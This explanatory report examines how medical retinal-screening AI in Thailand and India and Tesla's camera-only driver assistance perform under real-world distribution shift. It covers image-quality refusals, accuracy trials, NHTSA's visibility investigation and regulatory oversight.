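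Graders place each picture on a five-step scale: no retinopathy, mild, moderate, severe and proliferative, the stage at which fragile new vessels grow. They also check for macular oedema, a swelling at the centre of the retina. A flat photograph doesn't show the swelling, so they look for fatty deposits near the centre. Patients with moderate or worse retinopathy, or with oedema, normally get a referral to an eye specialist.

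Graders also differ widely in how often they call a picture ungradable. According to *Diabetic Retinopathy Assessment Variability Among Eye Care Providers*, the rate ranged from 3% to 27% among graders in one urban programme. An optometrist and a general ophthalmologist rejected more pictures than a retina specialist did.

### First results on stored pictures

A small team at Google started work on medical AI in 2015 and had a retinopathy model a year later, according to Google's *5 myths about medical AI, debunked*. The team used more than 130,000 pictures from EyePACS, an American screening network, and from three Indian hospital collections. Gulshan and colleagues published the first test results in 2016.

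Such results consist of two numbers. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the system flags, and specificity is the share of patients without it whom the system clears. The network outputs a probability of disease, and its makers choose the threshold above which it counts as a flag. A lower threshold raises sensitivity and lowers specificity. Brant and colleagues list Gulshan and colleagues' results at two thresholds:

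| Test pictures | Higher threshold: sensitivity / specificity | Lower threshold: sensitivity / specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 9,963 from the United States | 90.3% / 98.1% | 97.5% / 93.4% |
| 1,748 from France | 87.0% / 98.5% | 96.1% / 93.9% |

*Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019) then tested the system on stored pictures from Thailand's national screening programme. The system flagged 97% of cases of moderate or worse retinopathy, compared with 74% for the programme's human graders. Its specificity was 96%, compared with 98% for the graders. The pictures came from many camera models, so neither Thai patients nor Thai cameras seemed to reduce the system's accuracy much.

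But the test used only the 25,326 pictures that people could grade, out of nearly 30,000 collected. Because about 15% were excluded before scoring, the result describes the system's accuracy on readable pictures and does not measure how often a nurse would get no answer.

### Eleven Thai clinics

When Google brought its eye-screening system to 11 clinics in Thailand, the country had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and 200 retinal specialists, or one for every 22,500 patients. *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (MIT Technology Review, 2020) reports that the health ministry wanted to screen 60% of these patients every year.

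For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed the nurses who used the system. The team regularly visited the clinics, in Pathum Thani and Chiang Mai provinces, for eight months.

Before the system arrived, nurses photographed each patient's eyes and emailed the normal-looking pictures to an ophthalmologist in batches covering several weeks. Answers usually took another week or two. Some nurses sent suspicious pictures by instant message and typically heard back within days. Most nurses felt able to spot retinopathy but not to judge its severity. Beede and colleagues quote one as saying, "I know if it's not normal, but I don't know what to call it."

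The new system was supposed to give a result within ten minutes, but it rejected more than a fifth of the pictures. Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* gives a range of 8% to 39% for the rejection rate in Thailand, which may reflect differences between clinics. Nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the pictures came out blurred or with dark areas.

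Slow internet connections caused a separate problem. The system had to upload each picture before analysing it, so even a perfectly accurate model would have had the same delay. One nurse told the researchers that patients had been waiting since 6 a.m. and that she could screen only ten in the first two hours.

Some nurses still valued the system. Beede described one who had screened 1,000 patients on her own and was "unstoppable" with the system. Others hoped to learn from its results, or to use them as proof when doctors dismissed the nurses' own readings.

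### What happened to a refused patient

Suppose a woman comes for her yearly diabetes check. The nurse photographs both eyes, but the room is too bright and one picture has a dark patch. The system uploads it and returns "ungradable". The nurse may retake the picture or try to edit it while other patients wait. If the system still can't grade it, the nurse has to refer the woman to a specialist at another clinic on another day, and she may lose a day's pay and have to travel far.

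The nurse may see no sign of disease in the picture and think this is unnecessary. Under the old arrangement, a remote ophthalmologist would have looked at the picture too. The woman might have waited weeks for the answer, but she would have travelled only if the ophthalmologist saw a reason.

The researchers changed this rule during the study. *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020) explains that eye specialists began to review ungradable pictures together with the patient's medical records before anyone made a referral. This spared some patients an unnecessary trip and the worry that went with it. It also brought back the human review that the system was supposed to speed up, at least for the ungradable pictures.

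### The quality gate as a correction

The refusals come from a separate part of the system, which estimates whether a picture is good enough for the disease network's diagnosis to be used. This quality check is meant to correct for distribution shift by limiting diagnoses in the clinic to pictures similar to the readable ones on which the network's developers measured its accuracy.

The gate can't identify why a picture is poor, and the right response depends on the cause. A nurse can retake a blurred photograph, and drops may help with a narrow pupil. An unevenly lit picture may still have enough detail for a network trained on such pictures. Retaking the photograph won't help if the patient has a dense cataract, a clouding of the eye's lens that keeps light from reaching the camera properly. *Impact of targeted diabetic retinopathy training for graders in Vietnam* notes that these patients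 need a referral anyway, which makes the refusal useful in their case.

Patients whose pictures are refused as ungradable have an unusually high risk of eye disease, so an accuracy figure that excludes them does not cover a random sample of patients. *Diabetic Retinopathy Assessment Variability Among Eye Care Providers* cites a finding that half of the patients with ungradable pictures have significant eye disease of some kind.

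### What 210 refusals do to the result

Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have sight-threatening disease. The system rejects 21% of the 1,000, so 210 get no automated result. For the other 790, its sensitivity and specificity are both 95%.

If disease is equally common among the refused, they include 21 of the 100 cases. The system sees the remaining 79 and finds 75. Its published sensitivity would be 95%, but it has identified only 75% of the cases in the clinic. Whether the service finds the rest depends on how many refused patients go to the specialist:

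| Cases found per 100 | All refused patients attend | Half attend | None attend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease equally common among the refused | 96 | 86 | 75 |
| Disease twice as common among the refused | 97 | 79 | 62 |

The published sensitivity is 95% in all six situations. A programme that refers every patient whose image the system refuses to grade can therefore claim to miss almost nobody, provided that those patients all attend. Patients who can't afford the journey are the most likely to stay away.

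The gate also causes most of the unnecessary referrals. In the equal case, it refers 189 healthy patients, while the disease network wrongly flags 36. A better disease network could therefore eliminate at most 36 of the unnecessary referrals.

A patient has two eyes, so the share of patients with a refused picture can be larger than the share of pictures refused. If the system refuses 21% of pictures and refusals are independent between eyes, 38% of patients will have at least one refused picture. If both eyes always fail together, 21% will. The actual share is probably in between, since the same room, nurse and patient age affect both pictures.

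### The accuracy trial in Thailand

Beede and colleagues did their fieldwork alongside a study of the system's accuracy. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022) almost certainly reports that study, since the two papers share authors and the trial ran from December 2018 to March 2020. If so, the trial was not a later test of a system improved after the early problems.

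The trial covered 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites. The system gave its result and its advice on referral while the patient was still there, and a regional retina specialist checked every picture as a safeguard. The researchers then compared both with the agreed judgement of a panel of retina specialists. For disease that threatens sight, the results were:

| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
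|---|---|---|
| System | 91.4% | 95.4% |
| Regional specialists | 84.8% | 95.5% |

Out of 100 patients with such disease, the system would miss about 9 and the regional specialists about 15. This is strong evidence that the system remained accurate in real clinics, because nurses photographed ordinary patients during their normal work.

The trial gives less information about refusals because its 31.5% referral rate combines disease, ungradable pictures and poor eyesight. It also excluded patients whose eyes the staff could not photograph at all, which left out some of the hardest cases.

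In *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy*, a comment published with the trial, Yuan and Lee (2022) argue that several benefits remain "implied but unproven". For example, the trial did not establish that patients who get an immediate result are more likely to keep their appointment. They also doubt that finding more disease will help where there are too few specialists to treat it, and note that nobody had validated solutions for the slow connections and camera problems.

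### After 600,000 patients in India

The Indian evidence comes from long after Google's system was launched. Aravind Eye Hospitals had used it to screen about 600,000 people in the state of Tamil Nadu when Brant and colleagues, most of whom worked for Google or Aravind, checked its results. They sampled pictures about once a quarter from January 2019 to July 2023, taking one from each of 4,537 patients at 45 sites. Three American ophthalmologists graded each picture.

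The Indian clinics had a more thorough routine for handling poor photographs than the Thai clinics seem to have had. Staff took up to three photographs of each eye without drops. If all were ungradable, they widened the pupil with drops and tried again. They referred patients if the system still found one or both eyes ungradable, or if it flagged oedema or retinopathy that was moderate or worse.

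| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Cases left without a referral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe or proliferative retinopathy | 97.0% | 96.4% | 0% |
| The same, or macular oedema | 95.9% | 94.9% | 3.7% |

The system graded four of the 146 severe cases in the sample as moderate, but it still referred all 146. Missing none of them is a good result, though the true miss rate could still be as high as about 2%.

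The sensitivity of 97.0% covers only the pictures that the system accepted. With four cases underrated, it implies about 133 severe cases in the calculation, so the system rejected about 13 others that the graders could read. If those are included, the system recognised about 88% of the severe cases as severe, and the quality gate and the referral rule caught the rest.

The system rated 20.9% of the pictures (947) ungradable for retinopathy, compared with 13.1% for the graders. It therefore rejected at least 351 pictures that the graders could read, or 37% of its rejections. Brant and colleagues explain that they made the quality check strict to protect the accuracy of the diagnosis and that each institution could adjust it.

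The system rejected 32.5% of the pictures of people over 60 and 14.9% of those of younger people. People over 60 made up a third of the sample but more than half of the rejections. Brant and colleagues suspect that cataracts and pupils that do not widen fully explain the difference, but they had no photographs of the front of the eye to check this. Any accuracy figure based only on the accepted pictures therefore gives too little weight to older patients.

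The study's sampling makes it hard to compare with the Thai clinics. Each patient contributed one picture, possibly one that staff later retook, so 20.9% is not the share of patients who went home without a result. The study also kept only pictures on which all three graders reached a consensus. As with ImageNet, whose builders dropped pictures that annotators disagreed about, this probably made the test somewhat easier.

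### How much of the trouble remains

The early problems in Thailand were mainly the system's refusal to grade some pictures and poor internet connections, and the later results do not show that either problem went away. In India, the system refused about a fifth of pictures, close to the rate that frustrated Thai nurses. Better routines dealt with the consequences. Thai clinics had a specialist look at the picture before the patient had to travel, and Indian staff retook the picture after giving the patient pupil-dilating drops.

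In India, the graders couldn't read 13.1% of the pictures either, so these would probably have to be retaken or replaced by an examination in person. A more tolerant gate, or a network trained on more poor pictures, might recover the other 8 percentage points or so.

A looser quality gate can let through pictures that are too poor to grade. *Evaluating a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Grading System* tested a different product, which the Singapore Eye Research Institute had developed on pictures of eyes with pupils widened by drops. Field workers in 20 regions of India photographed 20,489 eyes with a hand-held camera and no drops. The software identified only 63% of the eyes that needed a referral for retinopathy. Its quality gate rejected 9% of the gradable eyes but accepted 35% of the ungradable ones, so many people received a diagnosis based on a picture that graders considered unreadable.

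Hand-held pictures can contain enough information for a good diagnosis. *Using deep learning to detect diabetic retinopathy on handheld non-mydriatic retinal images* describes a network trained on such pictures, also taken by field workers at 20 Indian sites, which reached 94% sensitivity and 96% specificity. The comparison suggests that much of the other system's drop in performance came from distribution shift, not from information missing in the pictures. It probably overstates the benefit of training on hand-held pictures, because the second network was trained and tested on different parts of the same collection and was not tested in a new place.

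An image-quality check protects patients only if it detects the bad images, and a similar check in a driving system works only if it detects when the cameras are dirty or affected by glare.

### What regulators ask for

MIT Technology Review pointed out in 2020 that approval in the United States and Europe depended mainly on accuracy, with no explicit requirement that a system improve patients' health. Google's partner company Verily obtained the CE mark, Europe's certification for such products, before the system ran in the Thai clinics. The mark also covered Thailand.

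The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared the first system of this kind, IDx-DR, in 2018, after a trial with 900 primary care patients. Use has grown slowly. Brant and colleagues cite a database of 107 million American patients that contains only 3,440 billing records for AI-backed eye screening from 2019 to 2023.

FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025) asked companies, clinicians and the public how they measure the performance of AI-enabled devices in use. It notes that developers test many of these devices mainly on stored data or fixed benchmarks, which aren't designed to predict how a device will behave as conditions in a clinic change. Its term "data drift" covers changes in patients, equipment and clinical practice, most of which are forms of distribution shift.

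The FDA's questions cover which measures people use, where the data come from, what should trigger a closer check and how users affect performance. The last is most relevant to the Thai clinics, where hurried nurses and bright rooms limited how many pictures the system could use. Comments were due by December 1, 2025. The FDA stressed that the request was for discussion only and set no new requirements.

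The Indian study shows why such monitoring is difficult. It sampled about 400 pictures a quarter, each of which needed review by three ophthalmologists. At the rate the study found, 400 pictures contain about 13 severe cases. If sensitivity fell from 97% to 80%, the expected number of severe cases rated too low would rise only from 0.4 to 2.6, so a single quarter's sample could easily miss the drop.

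A clinic can track the refusal rate every day without grading images. A sudden rise can be a sign of a dirty lens, a new camera or an untrained member of staff. Like the label-free estimates for camera traps, the rate can help people decide where to look, but it can't measure accuracy, since a network may also fail on sharp pictures.

Once the high-risk rules of the European Union's AI Act (2024) apply to medical devices, Article 10 will require developers to train and test on data that represent the intended use well enough. The data must also reflect, as far as the intended use requires, the particular places and conditions in which people will use the system. For a Thai screening programme, that would presumably mean pictures taken by busy nurses in ordinary rooms. A test set of only gradable pictures would be hard to justify under this rule if the clinics' cameras produce an unreadable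 picture every few patients.

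## Tesla's driver assistance in glare, fog and dust

A moving car can't retake a poor picture, so its software has to detect when the cameras can't see well enough, slow the car and alert the driver in time. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, is investigating whether Tesla's software fails to do this.

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) software steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over. It finds lanes, vehicles and pedestrians with cameras alone. Tesla began to drop radar in mid-2021 and at the same time introduced a "degradation detection system", software meant to recognise when the cameras' view is too poor and warn the driver.

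### From four crashes to nine

US rules require carmakers to report certain crashes that involve driver assistance. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*, which opened an investigation on October 17, 2024, lists four such reports. In each, a Tesla with Full Self-Driving (FSD) engaged crashed after entering an area where visibility was reduced by conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One car killed a pedestrian, and another crash caused a reported injury. According to *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*, the car in the fatal crash was a 2021 Model Y and the other three were Model 3s.

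This preliminary evaluation, PE24031, covered about 2.4 million vehicles. On March 18, 2026, NHTSA replaced it with an engineering analysis, EA26002, which covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles equipped with FSD. By then NHTSA had identified nine crashes, with one death and one injury, and it planned to examine six more recent incidents. An engineering analysis can lead to a recall, but NHTSA can also find no defect and close the case, as Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* explains.

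The nine crashes can't be converted into a crash rate, because nobody outside Tesla knows how far FSD has driven in fog or glare. NHTSA has asked Tesla for its monthly mileage in each driving mode, but those figures would not separate foggy miles from clear ones.

### The alleged defect

In 2024, NHTSA described the problem as a failure to "react appropriately" to poor visibility. It now describes the alleged defect more narrowly, as a failure of the degradation detection system "to detect a degraded state and to warn the driver appropriately".

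NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla, defines the conditions it covers as those that the car can't clear and that keep the system from properly classifying objects or the path ahead. Ordinary rain and darkness may not count, because wipers and headlights can deal with them. A bright light may not count either if the camera can compensate by changing its exposure.

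NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which closed the preliminary evaluation, gives the findings so far. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired its view, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers also revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each of them FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

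A late alert is of little use. Suppose a car is travelling at 100 km/h in fog, and a stopped lorry becomes visible at 50 metres. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react covers 42 metres before braking. If the brakes slow the car at 7 m/s², it hits the lorry at about 92 km/h. Even if software braked the moment the lorry appeared, the car would still hit it at about 30 km/h. If the car had already slowed to 64 km/h because of the fog, the same driver could stop in 49 metres. The system therefore has to respond to the fog before any obstacle is visible.

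### Which part failed?

A crash in glare or fog can have several causes, and each would leave different evidence:

| Possible cause | What it means | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar pictures | The frames showed the obstacle, but the network had not learned to recognise it in such conditions | A network trained on more frames of this kind finds the obstacle in the recording |
| Information loss | Glare, fog or dust hid the obstacle from the cameras | Neither people nor any network can find it, even in the raw sensor data |
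| Failure to warn | The software did not notice that its view was poor, or alerted the driver too late | The car's log of alerts and their times |

The alleged defect covers only the failure to warn the driver, but information loss and distribution shift can occur together. Dust might hide a lorry completely, which would be information loss. The detection software might also fail to recognise the dust and give no alert. That failure would be due to distribution shift if the software had learned from few dusty scenes.

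NHTSA has not attributed any of the nine crashes to Tesla's training data. The tests on Swiss roads showed that training on labelled bad-weather pictures can recover most of the accuracy a network loses in fog, but those networks had previously been trained only on fair-weather pictures. Tesla's training data probably include plenty of fog, so that result is little help in explaining these crashes.

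### An update, and crashes that may be missing

The fatal crash happened on November 28, 2023. Tesla submitted its report to NHTSA seven months later, on June 27, 2024, and began developing an update to the degradation detection system the next day.

Tesla told NHTSA that, by its own analysis, the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. Tesla does not claim any effect on the other six. Even for the three, the claim is weak, since an earlier alert could affect a crash without preventing it. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* and Land Line both report that the update "would have" affected three, which is stronger than Tesla's wording.

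NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the paper that opened the engineering analysis, raises concerns about the system "both as originally deployed and later updated". At that point NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

There may have been more than nine crashes. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its internal data and labelling had prevented it from consistently identifying crashes that happened with FSD engaged, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting for part of the period. The labelling seems to be of crash records, not training images.

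NHTSA's *Opening Resume ODI Report Identification Numbers* (2026) lists no complaints from drivers, which makes gaps in Tesla's records matter more. In a separate audit, the agency is checking how promptly Tesla reports crashes. Its *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025) notes that many of Tesla's reports arrived several months or more after the crash.

### What NHTSA asked in July 2026

NHTSA's letter of July 2, 2026 contains 24 numbered requests, several of them for measurements that an engineer would need to tell the possible causes apart. The agency asks for the greatest distance at which FSD can detect an object in clear air, fog, smoke and glare, and separately for the greatest distance at which it can classify one. It also asks how long the system takes to recognise poor visibility, how long it then takes to alert the driver, and which conditions it can't recognise at all.

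NHTSA also asks about two versions of the software that detects poor visibility, "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker". For each, it asks how many training, validation and test examples show fog, glare or airborne dust. The answers could show whether the software was trained on too few scenes like those in the crashes. NHTSA also requests the number of correct alarms, false alarms and misses, and the threshold above which the software raises an alarm.

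The choice of threshold involves a difficult trade-off, because blinding conditions are rare. Suppose they occur in 100 of every 100,000 minutes of driving:

| Threshold | Blinded minutes detected | Blinded minutes missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 95 | 5 | 999 | 91% |
| High | 70 | 30 | 100 | 59% |

The software misses six times as many dangerous minutes at the high threshold as at the low one, but at the low threshold a driver would soon learn to ignore the alarm. NHTSA therefore asks about every update since April 2023 that reduced false alarms or unnecessary braking in poor visibility, and whether it also led to more misses.

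An alert must also get the driver's attention. In 2024, Tesla changed the colour of the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. NHTSA wants to see any tests of how these changes affected drivers' ability to notice the alert and respond. Tesla's reason is not public, though a company might soften an alert because too many false ones annoy people.

Drivers who overestimate FSD have less reason to take over when the road is no longer visible. NHTSA lists 15 public statements by Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, and asks whether each one implies more capability than the system has. In one, Tesla claimed that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". In another, Musk wrote that it "can operate in all conditions", in reply to a post with a video describing FSD as struggling in fog, rain and direct sunlight.

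### "Radar Saves Us"

During the preliminary evaluation, Tesla gave NHTSA an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us". NHTSA considers it relevant to changes in the degradation detection system and to what Tesla understood about the limits of using cameras alone. The agency has asked for the messages, test records and data behind the document.

Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) argues that the document almost certainly contains Tesla's own evidence that radar detects things cameras miss. The document's contents are not public, so this is a guess from its title. If the guess is right, the document could show that Tesla knew of the cameras' weakness, but it wouldn't establish that radar would have prevented any of the nine crashes.

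### What raw sensor data can recover

On an earnings call in April 2025, Tesla said it had developed "direct photon-counting". According to NHTSA, Tesla claimed that this eliminates the degradation glare causes in the camera system. NHTSA has asked Tesla for a technical description, the test results, and a list of the cars with the feature.

The name suggests that the network gets readings straight from the sensor instead of the image signal processor's output. This could help where the processor would merge several bright shades into the same white, but it can't recover detail the sensor didn't record.

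Suppose each pixel can hold a charge equal to 10,000 photons. A patch of road sends 1,000 photons to a pixel and a dark car sends 900. Low sun scatters off the windscreen and adds the same amount of light to both:

| Light added by glare | Road | Dark car | Difference | Random noise | Difference divided by noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 900 | 100 | 32 | 3.2 |
| 8,000 photons | 9,000 | 8,900 | 100 | 95 | 1.1 |
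| 20,000 photons | 10,000 (full) | 10,000 (full) | 0 | – | 0 |

With moderate glare, the raw readings for the car and the road still differ, though the processor might have made both patches white. The network can find the car by averaging over many neighbouring pixels. With strong glare, the pixels for both are saturated and their readings are identical, so no software can tell the car from the road.

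A shorter exposure would have kept those pixels from filling up. At a quarter of the exposure, the road would give 5,250 and the car 5,225. That difference is about a third of the noise in one pixel, but averaging over a few hundred pixels would reveal it. Better exposure control may therefore help as much with strong glare as access to raw data.

Fog and dust differ from glare because they scatter light between the object and the camera, replacing part of the object's light with a pale haze. Raw data may preserve slightly more of the remaining contrast, but extra brightness levels help little once that contrast is far below the noise. Tesla's claim, as NHTSA reports it, covers only glare, so even if it is correct, it doesn't resolve the concern about fog and dust.

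The feature could also create a distribution shift. If Tesla trained its failsafe software on processed pictures, raw readings of the same fog would differ from the training data, and the old alarm threshold might no longer be suitable. NHTSA asks whether Tesla adjusted the thresholds when it introduced photon counting. It also asks how the feature's performance differs between hardware generations, whose raw readings may also differ.

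### Cameras alone or several sensors

Musk has given two main arguments for using cameras alone. One is that people drive with eyes and a brain, so cameras and a neural network should be enough. The other is that Tesla's vision software had become so good that radar only lowered the signal-to-noise ratio. In private messages that Electrek published, he conceded that vision with high-resolution radar would be better than vision alone, but said that no such radar existed at the time. Electrek says that such radars did exist and are now common, and that Tesla engineers reportedly warned Musk that rain or sun could blind the cameras and cause crashes.

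The comparison with people is only partly convincing, since people also crash in fog. Careful drivers slow down when they can't see, and the investigation is about whether FSD detects when poor visibility requires a similar response.

The argument about noise is stronger. A poor second sensor can make a system worse if the software gives it too much weight. Suppose a camera measures the distance to the car ahead with a typical error of 1 metre in clear air and 10 metres in fog, while a radar has an error of 3 metres in both. If the errors are independent, the possible combinations give:

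| Method | Error in clear air | Error in fog |
|---|---|---|
| Camera alone | 1.0 m | 10.0 m |
| Plain average of camera and radar | 1.6 m | 5.2 m |
| Weighted for clear air (90% camera, 10% radar) | 0.9 m | 9.0 m |
| Weighted for the actual conditions | 0.9 m | 2.9 m |

In clear air, the plain average is worse than the camera alone, as Musk's argument suggests. Weighting the sensors correctly removes this disadvantage. In fog, radar helps a great deal, but only if the software detects that the camera has become unreliable and changes the weights. Radar gives the software another way to detect this, since its readings can disagree with the camera's.

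Fortune (2024) reports that nearly all other companies working on autonomous vehicles add radar and laser sensors (lidar) to their cameras. Jalopnik argues that the conditions that impair FSD's cameras have little effect on either sensor. This is a good argument for radar, because radio waves pass through fog and dust much more easily than light does. But it overstates lidar's advantage, because fog also scatters the light that lidar uses to measure distance. Lidar helps more at night because it supplies its own light.

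Radar would probably help most with the vehicles ahead that FSD lost or never detected, because metal reflects radio waves well. Pedestrians reflect them much more weakly, so it is harder to judge whether radar would have helped in the fatal crash.

The alleged defect is separate from the dispute over radar. A car with only cameras could address NHTSA's concern by recognising poor visibility early and warning the driver in time, and a car with radar could still fail to do so.

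### Training data from the fleet

Tesla can collect training pictures with the same cameras that its customers use on the road. For distribution shift, this is a major advantage over web photographs, because the viewpoint, lens and sensor match and a very large fleet will encounter rare events that photographers could not stage. In one of the statements on NHTSA's list, Tesla claims that its fleet drives half a million miles every 3.5 minutes, or about 206 million miles a day, and that FSD can therefore react safely to any strange scenario, "no matter how rare".

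That conclusion doesn't follow from the mileage, because somebody or some program still has to find the rare scenes and establish what the right response was. Tesla's difficulty in consistently identifying its own crashes suggests that even events as serious as a collision aren't easy to find. More pictures of a lorry hidden by glare could teach a network to recognise the glare, but they can't teach it to see the lorry.

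Tesla also claimed in September 2026 that its crash rate was 4.1 times lower with FSD than with manual driving, based on 100 million kilometres in five European countries, according to Clubic's *Des vidéos de conducteurs de Tesla diffusées*. Tesla chose the data and the method, and nobody independent has audited them. The overall rate is also a poor measure of safety in fog. If 1% of driving takes place in fog and the crash rate there is ten times as high as elsewhere, the overall rate rises by only 9%.

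In November 2026, Tesla began releasing version 15 of FSD to a small group of customers. Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026) reproduces the company's announcement and release notes. Tesla claims "25x better handling of safety critical cases", which it describes in the notes as a 25x improvement in the "critical intervention rate". It credits a new vision encoder, trained on millions of internet videos so that it generalises better and needs less data. Tesla is therefore adding internet videos to its fleet recordings.

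These are Tesla's own claims, and the company doesn't explain in the notes how it counted critical interventions. If it counts driver takeovers, the measure could miss cases where the driver saw the danger too late or got no warning, which are the cases NHTSA is investigating. In the notes, Tesla promises better speed handling in bad weather but does not mention detecting glare or fog. It also says it has made driver monitoring less strict in the faster driving profiles, although FSD relies on an attentive driver when its cameras fail.

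### A controlled test with reflective clothing

Crashes differ in weather, road, speed and software version, so crash reports are poor evidence about any single cause. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, ran a test that kept most of these fixed. The test shows how much a change in appearance can affect a car's ability to detect a person, though it did not involve Tesla or FSD.

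In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2024) tested the automatic brakes of three 2023 models: a Honda CR-V, a Mazda CX-5 and a Subaru Forester. Each car approached at 40 km/h while an adult-sized mannequin crossed the road at night. The researchers varied the street lighting and the mannequin's clothing. The mannequin wore black, white, black with reflective strips, or black trousers with a highly reflective jacket (Autobody News, *Pedestrian Safety Gear Fails to Aid Automated Crash Prevention*).

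According to Planetizen's (2025) summary of the results, the Honda and the Mazda hit the mannequin when it wore reflective strips arranged like those on road workers' clothing. The Honda also hit it when it wore a reflective jacket. The Subaru stopped for the mannequin in most tests. Some systems did worse with the strips than with plain black clothing.

Too little light can't explain that last result, because reflective strips send more light back to the car. One possible cause is that the strips look like a few bright bars at night, and a network trained on few images of people in such clothing may not recognise a person. The strips could also be bright enough to saturate the surrounding pixels, or to make the camera shorten its exposure, which would leave the rest of the body too dark to see. The Subaru's result shows that a car can avoid most of these collisions, but it doesn't show which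 cause is right, because the three cars differ in both hardware and software. Testing several networks on the same recordings would give better evidence.

IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* also cites research in which automatic braking reduced pedestrian crashes by 27% overall but made almost no difference on dark roads. Most fatal pedestrian crashes happen at night.

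### Where the case stands

Tesla's answers to the July letter were due on August 12, 2026. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave Tesla until September 23 to complete eight of them, including those on "Radar Saves Us", photon counting, the details of each crash and the design of driver alerts. The answers on detection distance and the failsafe's training data were still due in August. None of the answers appears to be public.

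Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) lists the March upgrade as the latest step in the visibility case, with no recall or closure. The article was written after a Tesla hit a police car in California on October 13. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD engaged. Investigators have not confirmed that FSD was on or that poor visibility played any part, so the crash can't yet count as evidence about degraded cameras.

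Outsiders may never be able to check the evidence. When Land Line looked at NHTSA's page for the investigation, nearly all of the 55 documents there either were completely redacted or contained Tesla's requests for redaction.
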